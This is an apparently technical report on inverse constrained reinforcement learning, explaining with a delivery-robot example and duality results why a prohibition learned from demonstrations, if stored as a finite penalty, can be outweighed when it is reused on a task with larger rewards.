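# When a learned constraint is mistaken for a preference and reused on a new task

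## Constraints, preferences and the reuse of learned restrictions

Learning from demonstration trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a driving program, by letting it observe someone who already does the job well. The demonstrator also shows what to avoid. For example, a driver stays under the speed limit, and a warehouse worker walks around a marked area. A learner can store such a restriction and reuse it on other jobs in the same place. But a demonstrator may avoid something because a rule forbids it, or because they dislike it and would accept it only for enough in return. These two reasons often lead to the same behaviour on the original job, but they may not on a new job with different rewards. A learner that has stored a prohibition as a dislike may then break it.

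The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. The field uses different formulas to express "forbidden" and "disliked".

### Rewards, costs and budgets

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of making decisions over many steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ that assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for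 less.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\alpha$. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual statement of the problem, which goes back to work by Altman in 1999:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \alpha .$$

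Here, the cost only determines which policies are eligible and is not subtracted from the reward. The agent then picks the eligible policy with the highest reward. A model can have several cost functions, each with its own limit.

If the budget is zero and costs are never negative, the constraint is hard, because the average cost can be zero only if practically every run has zero cost. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) states this version directly, requiring the constraint to hold with probability 1 at every time step. Multiplying the reward for a violation by a million would not change the agent's choice of policy, because policies that violate the constraint are not eligible.

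A positive budget gives a budgeted constraint. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, use the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint would apply this limit to every trip, while a budgeted one applies it to the average, so some trips may use more. If entering a zone counts as 1 against a budget of 0.1, then (ignoring discounting) the agent may enter once on one run in ten. A larger reward may give the agent more incentive to use that allowance, but it does not increase the allowance. Gaurav and colleagues point out that in an environment with randomness an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. Anwar and colleagues set out to learn hard constraints but used a very small positive budget, because the neural network that represents their constraint never outputs an exact zero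 and a budget of zero would have ruled out every policy.

A preference has no budget at all. It has a strength $w$, and the agent subtracts that number from the reward whenever it does the disliked thing:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - w\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] .$$

Now $w$ is subtracted from the agent's reward when it crosses, so the agent crosses if doing so brings more than $w$ in extra reward. This penalty is the form in which a learner stores a preference.

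The literature uses "soft constraint" inconsistently, sometimes for a constraint and sometimes for a preference. For Gaurav and colleagues, as for Anwar and colleagues, it means a constraint with a positive budget. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) use it for a penalty subtracted from the reward, so that the agent minimises the sum of penalties instead of keeping within a limit. Their motivating case is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. In their grid-world experiments, each step reduces the reward by 4 and each violation reduces it by 50. Leaving aside discounting and the occasional failed move, the agent therefore loses less reward by taking a detour of up to twelve extra steps than by committing one violation, but loses more if the detour is longer. That is a preference in the sense defined above, although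 a strong one. In robotics, *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) uses "hard" for what a task needs in order to succeed and "soft" for how a person would like the robot to do it. From here on, this report uses "budgeted constraint" and "preference" instead of "soft constraint".

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses "preference" in a second sense, to refer to the data. The learner infers a constraint from human preferences rather than from demonstrations.

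### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain behaviour presumed to be good, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. In a well-known early application, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks and inferred how drivers trade off road types, speeds and turns. They expressed the learned costs in seconds, which makes it clear that these are preferences, since a driver will make a turn if it saves more seconds than the turn is worth.

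Inferring a reward function from behaviour is ill-posed because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. IRL methods differ mostly in how they choose among the candidates.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the constraints instead. Anwar and colleagues motivate it by saying that most objectives have the form "do this, while not doing those other things", and that only the first half is easy to write down. In their example, an agent wants to reach a goal quickly, and the shorter route crosses a lower bridge. The expert takes the upper bridge because a lion is sitting on the lower one. A learner that knows the reward but not about the lion can see that the expert gave up reward and infer that a constraint rules out the lower bridge.

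The algorithms automate that inference. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that computes the best policy under the constraints found so far, compares it with the expert's, marks as forbidden a region that only the computed policy enters, and repeats until the two policies agree. An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), samples trajectories that would score better on the task's objective than the demonstrated ones and treats them as unsafe, on the assumption that a competent demonstrator would otherwise have taken them.

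All of this requires a known reward, and most ICRL work assumes one. Gaurav and colleagues explain that it is difficult to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both, so they fix the reward and learn only the constraints. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) still assume a known reward in their main setting, though they treat an unknown reward as a side case. This assumption biases the results towards constraints. If the stated reward is complete, any reward the demonstrator passes up must be due to a constraint or to noise, so a dislike that nobody wrote into the reward is learned as a prohibition. Plain IRL has the opposite bias, because it outputs only a reward function and can therefore represent a prohibition only as a negative reward.

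### The maximum-entropy likelihood

To compare explanations, a learner needs to know how probable the demonstrations are under each one. Most of the work described here gets this from the model of Ziebart and colleagues, which Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended to constraints. For demonstrations $\mathcal{D} = \{\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N\}$, a reward $r$ and a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs,

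$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid r, C) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\xi_i \text{ avoids } C]}{\sum_{\xi \text{ avoids } C} e^{\beta R(\xi)}} ,$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

The demonstrator chooses only among the permitted trajectories, and chooses better ones more often. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by $e^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a trajectory worth 3 more is about twenty times as likely. The parameter $\beta$ measures the demonstrator's competence. At zero the demonstrator acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. The formula is called "maximum entropy" because Ziebart and colleagues derived it as the distribution that matches the observed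 behaviour without further assumptions.

The model makes some strong assumptions, including that actions have predictable results (there are extensions for random environments), that the demonstrations are independent of one another, and that the demonstrator never violates a constraint. A single trajectory through a forbidden region makes the product zero, which eliminates that constraint as a candidate even if every other demonstration respects it.

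When the reward is fixed, the numerators are the same for every candidate $C$ that excludes none of the demonstrations. Only the sum in the denominator changes, and the likelihood rises as that sum falls. So the search favours constraints that rule out high-reward trajectories nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry add these constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the likelihood most.

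In the formula, a learner can treat an avoided region as a constraint by putting it into $C$, or as a preference by leaving $C$ empty and lowering $R$ for every trajectory that enters the region.

### Why reuse a restriction at all

The main reason to reuse a learned constraint is that it can apply across tasks, as a speed limit applies to every journey. In Scobee and Sastry's car example, a generic model allows speeds up to 500 km/h, but a particular road prohibits anything above 100. A learner that has inferred this limit from one set of trips should not need a new set for each destination. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, make a similar point about drivers, who may be aggressive or cautious and may want the shortest road or the prettiest, but who all face the same speed limits and lane boundaries. Kim,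 Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

Learned constraints can also be reused in situations for which no demonstrations exist. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, give the example of a learner that has watched cars turn left and right at a junction and now has to drive straight on. It has no demonstration of this to copy, but keeping a safe distance matters just as much. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe generalising to similar contexts as a key motivation for inferring an expert's safety preferences.

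Here, reuse means task transfer, in which the environment and the true restriction stay the same and only the reward changes. The agent learns from demonstrations of the source task and reuses what it learned in the target task. Other work considers broader kinds of reuse. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want rewards that carry over to environments with different dynamics, where the same action has a different result. Yue and colleagues let the dynamics, the reward and even the true constraint change between environments.

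### The delivery robot

This report uses a small invented example throughout, similar to a pair of routes worth 10 and 9 in the survey by Liu and colleagues. A delivery robot can reach its destination by a short route through a marked zone, which earns a reward of 10, or by a detour around the zone, which earns 7. A demonstrator does the job ten times and takes the detour each time. Later the robot gets a new task in the same building, with the same marked zone. In this task, the short route earns a reward of 30 and the detour earns 12.

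| | Short route through the zone | Detour | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source task | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Target task | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The reward gap is the reward, before any penalty, of the best behaviour that enters the zone minus that of the best behaviour that stays out. The demonstrator took ten detours around the zone and gave up 3 units of reward each time, so the zone evidently matters. Robots may be forbidden to enter it at all, but the detours would also make sense if entering were only a nuisance, worth giving up 3 units to avoid but possibly not 18.

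The learner can mistake a constraint for a preference, or a preference for a constraint. This report is about the first error. Suppose that a zone is off limits, but the learner records only a finite penalty for entering it. If going through the zone earns enough extra reward in the target task, the robot will enter it.

The reverse error is to record a prohibition where there was only a preference or no objection. The robot then takes the detour worth 12 when the route worth 30 was allowed. It breaks no rule but does its job badly, and the error is common. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm twenty trajectories on a six-by-six grid, half from an expert who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. It correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles that neither expert had happened to visit. Kim and colleagues warn that learning from a single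 task tends to forbid everything the expert did not do, even though only part of it was unsafe. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) reports that an agent that reused restrictions from a pushing task while steering to a goal incurred less cost but also earned less reward.

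## Why demonstrations from one task fit both readings

In the source task, the delivery robot's short route earns 10 and the detour earns 7. If entering the zone carries a penalty $w$, the short route is worth $10-w$, so a demonstrator who wants the most reward takes the detour whenever $w$ is above 3. A demonstrator who is forbidden to enter the zone also takes the detour. A penalty of 4, a penalty of 4,000 and a prohibition would therefore all result in ten detours out of ten, and more demonstrations of the same job would not help a learner choose among them.

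Demonstrations reveal slightly more when the demonstrator is imperfect. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$, a penalty of 4 would lead to a crossing on about 27% of trips, so ten detours with no crossings are evidence against a penalty that small. But a penalty of 20 would lead to a crossing on about one in 24 million trips, and no realistic set of demonstrations can distinguish that penalty from a prohibition.

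### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The same thing happens far beyond two routes and one zone, and the reason lies in how constrained problems are solved. Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and cost of a policy $\pi$. The Lagrangian of a constrained problem with budget $\alpha$ folds the constraint into the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; J_r(\pi) \;-\; \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\alpha\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

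The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. A solver raises it while the policy's cost is above the budget and lowers it while the cost is below. For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\alpha$ is constant and does not affect which policy is best. The problem is then an unconstrained one with the reward $r - \lambda c$, which is the formula for a preference of strength $\lambda$.

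Let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches for a given multiplier $\lambda$. The penalty term never reduces the reward of a policy within the budget, so $d(\lambda)$ is at least $P^*$, the best reward obtainable within the budget. Strong duality holds if the lowest value of $d(\lambda)$ equals $P^*$.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for constrained reinforcement learning with bounded rewards under Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that stays strictly below the budget. Duality usually needs concavity, but expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof therefore describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, and any weighted average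 of two policies' shares also belongs to some policy. For example, if one policy earns 10 at a cost of 1 and another earns 7 at a cost of 0, a third earns 7.3 at a cost of 0.1. The best obtainable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition is enough for strong duality. The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the slope of this function, or roughly the extra reward obtainable per unit of a small increase in budget.

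A hard constraint seems to fall outside the theorem, since no policy can have a cost strictly below zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a weaker condition will do when there are finitely many states and actions, because the set of permitted occupancy measures then has flat sides. The robot shows how this works. If $p$ is the probability of taking the short route and the budget is zero, then

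$$L \;=\; 10p + 7(1-p) - \lambda p \;=\; 7 + (3-\lambda)\,p .$$

For $\lambda < 3$, the best choice is $p=1$, which gives $d(\lambda) = 10-\lambda$. For $\lambda \ge 3$, $d(\lambda)=7$, which is what the robot earns under the prohibition. Every $\lambda \ge 3$ is therefore an optimal multiplier, and these are the same penalties that explained the detour (at $\lambda = 3$ the two routes tie).

This carries over to any finite environment with a hard constraint that some policy can meet. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies (ones that never randomise), so some finite penalty makes every one that violates the constraint worse than the best one that complies. Above that penalty, the unconstrained problem has the same best policies as the constrained one. The penalty needed depends on the task's rewards.

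### Equal value without equal safety

Budgeted constraints behave differently. Suppose the robot may enter the zone on one trip in ten. The best policy uses the whole allowance and earns 7.3 on average, and the optimal multiplier is 3. With that penalty, the short route is worth $10-3=7$, the same as the detour, so every policy is optimal for the unconstrained problem, including one that enters the zone on every trip. The robot always enters if the penalty is below 3 and never enters if it is above 3, so no penalty makes entering on one trip in ten the only optimal policy.

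Strong duality guarantees only that the constrained problem and its dual have equal optimal values. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states that the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ include the solutions of the constrained problem, but may also include unsafe policies. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and is otherwise rewarded for being in a third. At the optimal multipliers, all three regions give the same reward, so every policy is again optimal. This happens because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a budget may make randomising necessary. Lindner and colleagues used this fact to prove that in some CMDPs every reward that IRL could return has unsafe optimal policies. Their argument requires a constraint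 that only a randomising policy can satisfy optimally, so it does not apply to a single hard constraint like the robot's.

Noise in the demonstrator removes the ties and makes the learner's problem worse. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that if the demonstrator's objective includes a strictly convex regulariser, such as the entropy bonus behind the maximum-entropy model, and Slater's condition holds, then the constrained problem and the one with reward $r-\lambda^* c$ have the same unique solution. In the robot's case with $\beta=1$, a demonstrator with a budget of one crossing in ten and one with a penalty of about 5.2 both cross on exactly 10% of trips, so the learner could not tell them apart even with unlimited data from this task.

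### Constraint inference as reward inference

Duality runs from a known constraint to a penalty, and a learner has to go the other way, from behaviour to whatever caused it. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the equivalence survives the reversal. They start from a formulation of constraint inference by Kim and colleagues with three nested searches:

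$$\max_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[\,J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\,\Big].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of cost functions the learner considers. The innermost search finds the policy that performs best relative to the expert. The outer two searches look for a cost function and a multiplier under which even that policy does no better than the expert.

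Their Theorem 4.1 has two parts. The first says that if $\mathcal{F}$ is closed under positive scaling, so that it contains $\lambda c$ whenever it contains $c$, the search over $\lambda$ is redundant. The proof takes two steps:

- Fixing $\lambda=1$ only narrows the search, so the version without a multiplier cannot do better than the full one.
- Any pair $(c,\lambda)$ in the full search amounts to subtracting the single function $\lambda c$. That function is already in $\mathcal{F}$, so the version without a multiplier cannot do worse either.

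The remaining problem is to find a function that makes the expert optimal when subtracted from the known reward. This is reward inference with part of the reward already known.

The second part connects this to standard IRL, where the order is reversed, with the search over policies outside and the search over rewards inside. It assumes that the set of policies is compact and that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same bounded features. A policy then matters only through its expected feature totals, and Sion's minimax theorem lets the two searches be swapped if the set of achievable totals is convex and compact. The paper argues for convexity one feature at a time, which is not quite enough, because a policy may be able to maximise either of two features but not both at once. If the learner may use any policy, the blending argument for occupancy measures proves convexity.

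The theorem means that a learner can recover a constrained expert's behaviour in the source task without representing a constraint. It stores $\lambda^* c$, the cost function for the restriction scaled by a multiplier that depends on the source task. This scale doesn't matter in a constraint because, as Gaurav and colleagues point out, multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. In a penalty, however, the scale determines whether the penalty outweighs the reward for violating the restriction. Yue and colleagues characterise the solutions under both readings. For the robot, any positive cost for entering the zone is consistent with the expert, but a correction to the reward has to subtract at least 3, the source task's reward gap. Hugessen and colleagues, whose simpler learner performed comparably to constraint-based ones on simulated robots, reply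 that the stored function can still serve as a constraint in a new task if a solver finds a new multiplier for it.

### When the reward is unknown as well

So far the learner has known that the routes have rewards of 10 and 7. If it has to infer the rewards too, it can attribute part of the restriction's effect to them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions that have rewards of 0 and 2. The demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model and may choose the better action at most 75% of the time. Without this limit it would choose that action 88% of the time, so with the limit it does so exactly 75% of the time. A learner unaware of the limit concludes that the rewards differ by about 1.1. A learner that knows the limit can conclude only that they differ by at least 1.1, because any larger difference would also produce 75%. The remaining 0.9 of the true difference is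 the constraint's multiplier. More generally, they proved that whenever the demonstrator reaches a constraint's limit, adding any positive multiple of that constraint's cost function to a reward that fits the demonstrations gives another reward that fits.

That learner was at least given the constraint. If a learner is given neither the reward nor the constraint, the ten detours fit three explanations. The robot might gain 3 by entering the zone but be forbidden to enter. It might gain 3 by entering but also incur a penalty of 5. Or it might face no ban or penalty and get 2 more reward on the detour, perhaps because the floor there is smoother. This last explanation is the most dangerous for reuse because a new task replaces the old reward. If the learner has attributed the restriction entirely to that reward, the restriction disappears, leaving no penalty for entering the zone.

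This is why Gaurav and colleagues take the reward as given. Liu, Luo and colleagues give the same reason in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and describe the usual goal as finding the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. The assumption prevents a restriction from being attributed to the reward, but it does not show whether the restriction is a prohibition or a preference, since the robot's rewards were known from the start and every penalty above 3 still fitted.

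### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f$ map each candidate reward function to the data it would generate, and let $g$ map it to whatever the user ultimately wants, such as a policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two candidates with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on the same grouping of reward functions.

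The test extends easily to candidates that include prohibitions. Let $f$ give the behaviour in the source task and $g$ the behaviour in the tasks where the robot will reuse what it learned. For a robot that maximises reward, three readings of the ten detours compare like this:

| Reading | Gap of 3 (source task) | Gap of 4 | Gap of 18 (target task) | Gap of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | Detour | Detour | Enters | Enters |
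| Penalty of 20 | Detour | Detour | Detour | Enters |
| Prohibition | Detour | Detour | Detour | Detour |

If the robot will only ever do jobs with gaps of 3 and 4, a learner can pick any of the three readings without consequence. The ambiguity becomes harmful once the robot also has to do the job with a gap of 18, because with a penalty of 5 it would enter the zone. A penalty of 20 would keep it out at a gap of 18 but not at 25. Whether an ambiguity is harmful therefore depends on the tasks ahead as much as on the demonstrations, and perfect imitation in the source task doesn't show whether it is.

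When a constraint allows a limited number of violations, there may be no penalty that is harmless to reuse. With an allowance of one trip in ten, the penalty must be exactly 3 in the source task and exactly 18 in the target task for that policy to be optimal. This is a small example of a second result by Lindner and colleagues, that two tasks may share a constraint even though no shared penalty reproduces the best behaviour in both.

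Better algorithms cannot remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if a source of data doesn't distinguish two possibilities, nothing computed from that data can distinguish them either. A learner given only behaviour from the source task can still favour one reading, but only because of an assumption its designers built in.

### The demonstrator who would break the rule in an emergency

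Suppose the demonstrator would cross the marked zone to bring a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped. Avoiding the zone then seems to have been a preference with a very large $w$ rather than a hard constraint. Glazier and colleagues treat the speeding driver in their motivating example this way.

But a rule with an exception may fit equally well, with entering counted as a violation on ordinary days but not during an emergency. In a CMDP, the state can record whether there is an emergency, and the cost function can assign entering a 1 when there is none and a 0 when there is one. The constraint is still hard. Liu, Luo and colleagues allow for such cases when they call real constraints context-dependent, giving the example of a driver whose implicit speed limit shifts with traffic, weather and social norms.

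The two descriptions differ in what the demonstrator would do for money. If the penalty is 1,000 and a routine delivery has a reward gap of 5,000, a demonstrator with a preference takes the short route, while one whose rule has an exception for emergencies still goes around. Being willing to break a rule to save a life doesn't show that someone would break it for enough profit.

A third possibility is that the demonstrator has a small budget for crossings, and here source-task data do help. A demonstrator allowed to cross on one trip in ten would do so even for a gain of 3. The chance of seeing no crossing is about 35% in ten trips but almost zero in a hundred.

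By the test of Skalse and colleagues, the choice between a large penalty and a rule with an exception is harmless if the robot only makes ordinary deliveries with gaps far below 1,000, but harmful if it may be offered a very lucrative routine job. Storing an unconditional prohibition is also harmless for ordinary deliveries, and it keeps the robot out of the zone for the lucrative job, but it keeps the robot out even when someone needs the defibrillator. Watching the demonstrator respond to a real emergency would show that the prohibition is not unconditional. It would not distinguish a large penalty from a rule with an exception, because in an emergency the stakes are high and the exception also applies.

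## How a new reward outweighs a learned penalty

Suppose a learner infers from the ten detours a penalty of 10 for entering the marked zone. In the source task, the short route is then worth $10-10=0$ and the detour 7, so the robot takes the detour, as the demonstrator did. The target task's designers add the same penalty to the new reward without adjusting it, which makes it a frozen penalty. The short route is now worth $30-10=20$ and the detour 12, so the robot drives through the zone. The planner found the best route for its objective, but that objective represents the demonstrator's rule against entering the zone as a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

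A learner that sees ten detours could easily infer a penalty of about 10. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta=1$, a demonstrator with a penalty of 10 would make ten detours in a row about 99% of the time, so raising the penalty further, even to infinity, increases that probability by less than one percentage point. Many learners also have a regulariser, a term that favours small corrections, which will outweigh this improvement.

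### The penalty against the gap

Write the target task's reward gap as $g' = R_{\text{in}}-R_{\text{out}}$, where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the best reward with entering the zone and $R_{\text{out}}$ the best without. If outcomes are predictable and the robot pays a penalty $w$ once per trip for entering, its best route through the zone is worth $R_{\text{in}}-w$. It therefore stays out only if

$$w \;\ge\; g' ,$$

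with a tie when the two are equal. The source task imposes the same condition with its own gap $g$, so the learner knows only that $w \ge g$. Any penalty with $g < w < g'$ reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in the source task and fails in the target task. For the delivery robot, that means any penalty between 3 and 18.

The difference $w-g$ is a safety margin, and the penalty fails when the gap grows by more than this margin. The gap can grow because there is a larger reward on the far side of the zone, or because the permitted route earns less. In an example of the second case from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the forbidden route earns 10 in both tasks. The permitted route earns 9 in the source task, and the learner stores a penalty of $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. In the new task the permitted route earns only $9-2\eta$. The forbidden route is worth $9-\eta$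 after the penalty, so the agent takes it.

Even a change of units can make the reward outweigh the learned penalty. If the designers count the original delivery in smaller units, so that the routes earn 40 and 28 instead of 10 and 7, the gap between them grows from 3 to 12, and a penalty of 10 no longer keeps the robot out.

The condition needs more care if the robot can incur the penalty several times. Suppose the short route crosses five cells of the zone and the learner has stored a penalty of 2 per cell, which again makes 10. A new task might offer a route that clips a single cell at the corner. The penalty for that route is only 2, so a gap of 2.5 is enough to send the robot in, although the source task's gap was 3. In general, with $J_r$ and $J_c$ as before, the penalty per unit of cost has to satisfy

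$$w \;\ge\; \max_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi)>0}\; \frac{J_r(\pi)-R_{\text{out}}}{J_c(\pi)} .$$

The most dangerous behaviour is the one that gains the most reward per unit of penalty, which may not be the one that gains the most overall.

An agent with some randomness in its choices switches only slightly less abruptly. With $\beta=1$ and a single penalty of 10, it would enter the zone on about one trip in 1,100 in the source task and on all but about one trip in 3,000 in the target task.

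### A new task can beat any margin

Yue and colleagues give the standard example of this failure. In the source task, path $\tau_1$ passes through an unsafe state and earns 2, while path $\tau_2$ avoids that state and earns 1. The expert takes $\tau_2$. A learner that knows these rewards can explain this choice by adding a correction of $-1-\beta$ at the unsafe state, for some $\beta>0$ ($\beta$ is the margin here, not the demonstrator's competence). In the target task, $\tau_1$ earns $2+\beta$ and $\tau_2$ earns $1-\beta$.

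| | Unsafe path $\tau_1$ | Safe path $\tau_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Source reward | $2$ | $1$ |
| Source reward plus correction | $1-\beta$ | $1$ |
| Target reward | $2+\beta$ | $1-\beta$ |
| Target reward plus correction | $1$ | $1-\beta$ |

The gap has grown from 1 to $1+2\beta$, while the penalty is still $1+\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a 5% rise in one reward and a 10% fall in the other are enough for the unsafe path to win.

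The target rewards contain $\beta$, so Yue and colleagues have fitted the new task to the correction the learner chose. This proves that no margin is safe against every possible task, but it doesn't show how often a realistic new task would exceed the margin.

They also work through a small grid in which the goal is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.7, and a forbidden cell lies on the direct path. At the cell just before it, going straight on is worth 4.9 and going around is worth about 2.4. A correction of $-3$ lowers the value of going straight on to 1.9, so the agent goes around. In their target environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are unreliable. Going straight on is then worth 6.8 even after the correction, against about 4.0 for going around, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The unreliable moves widen the gap, but the agent would still go straight on if only the goal's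 reward changed, because going around would be worth about 4.8.

### What a learned hard constraint guarantees

Yue and colleagues contrast this with a learner that stores a cost function and applies it as a constraint with a budget of zero. Their result depends on the reward advantage $A(s,a)$, the extra reward an agent would expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert, compared with following the expert throughout. If the advantage is positive, the expert has passed up an action with higher expected reward. Since the expert is optimal among agents that obey the constraint, that action must violate it.

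Their Assumption 5.1 requires some overlap between the profitable violations of the two tasks. With $A$ for the source task and its expert, and $A'$ for the target task and its expert, the set

$$G=\{(s,a): A(s,a)>0\}\,\cap\,\{(s,a): A'(s,a)>0\}$$

must not be empty. Lemma 5.2 then states that, under a hard constraint, any cost function $\hat c$ that the constraint learner infers from the source task prevents the agent from taking the actions in $G$ in the target task. The proof is short. For $(s,a)\in G$ the learner must have assigned $\hat c(s,a)>0$, provided its estimation error is small enough. A policy that ever takes this action has a positive expected cost and exceeds a budget of zero. The new reward $r'$ plays no part in that second step, so no increase in it can make the policy eligible.

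The lemma assumes that the restriction is hard. It does not help a learner tell whether the demonstrator was obeying a prohibition or acting on a preference. A learner that assumes a prohibition gets this protection even if that assumption is wrong.

The protection also covers only $G$. Suppose the building has a second marked zone that was on no useful route in the source task. Entering it would not have earned the demonstrator more reward, so the advantage of entering was not positive. Under Yue and colleagues' definition of a feasible cost, a learner facing a hard constraint would assign that zone no cost. If the zone becomes a shortcut in a later task, the robot will take it.

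The proof also has a gap. The definition requires only that a profitable forbidden action lead to some cost, possibly later, if the agent then follows the expert's policy. A learner could therefore put the whole cost on the cell at the far end of the zone. This would still explain the detours, but in a task that rewards collecting a parcel from the middle of the zone, the robot could go in, pick it up and turn back without incurring the cost. The lemma holds if the learner puts the cost on the forbidden action itself, as the proof assumes.

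The physics of the source environment can affect a learned constraint too. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learners tend to recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. If a robot needs a metre to brake, the learned boundary will include the metre before the zone. This is harmless if only the reward changes, but a heavier robot with a longer braking distance would need a different boundary.

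### When a correction fails

Theorem 5.3 gives conditions under which a reward correction $\Delta r$ fails. It assumes finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, a hard constraint and the same overlap $G$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total corrected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the source expert afterwards. Let $Q'(s,a)$ be the same quantity in the target task, with the target expert. These values satisfy

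$$YQ = r+\Delta r, \qquad Y'Q' = r'+\Delta r ,$$

where $Y = I-\gamma P\pi_E$ and $Y' = I-\gamma P'\pi'_E$. The matrix $P$ contains the transition probabilities and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, with primes for the target task. The correction is the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$Q' = Q + D, \qquad D = (Y')^{-1}\big[\,r'-r+(Y-Y')\,Q\,\big].$$

$D$ is the amount by which each action's value shifts between the tasks. The theorem states that the correction leads to unsafe behaviour if, in some state $s$, there is a forbidden action $a_C$ with $(s,a_C)\in G$ such that, for the expert's action $a_E$ and every other action $a_O$,

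$$Q(s,a_E)\ge Q(s,a_C), \qquad Q(s,a_E)\ge Q(s,a_O),$$
$$Q(s,a_E)-Q(s,a_C) \;<\; D(s,a_C)-D(s,a_E),$$
$$Q(s,a_O)-Q(s,a_C) \;<\; D(s,a_C)-D(s,a_O).$$

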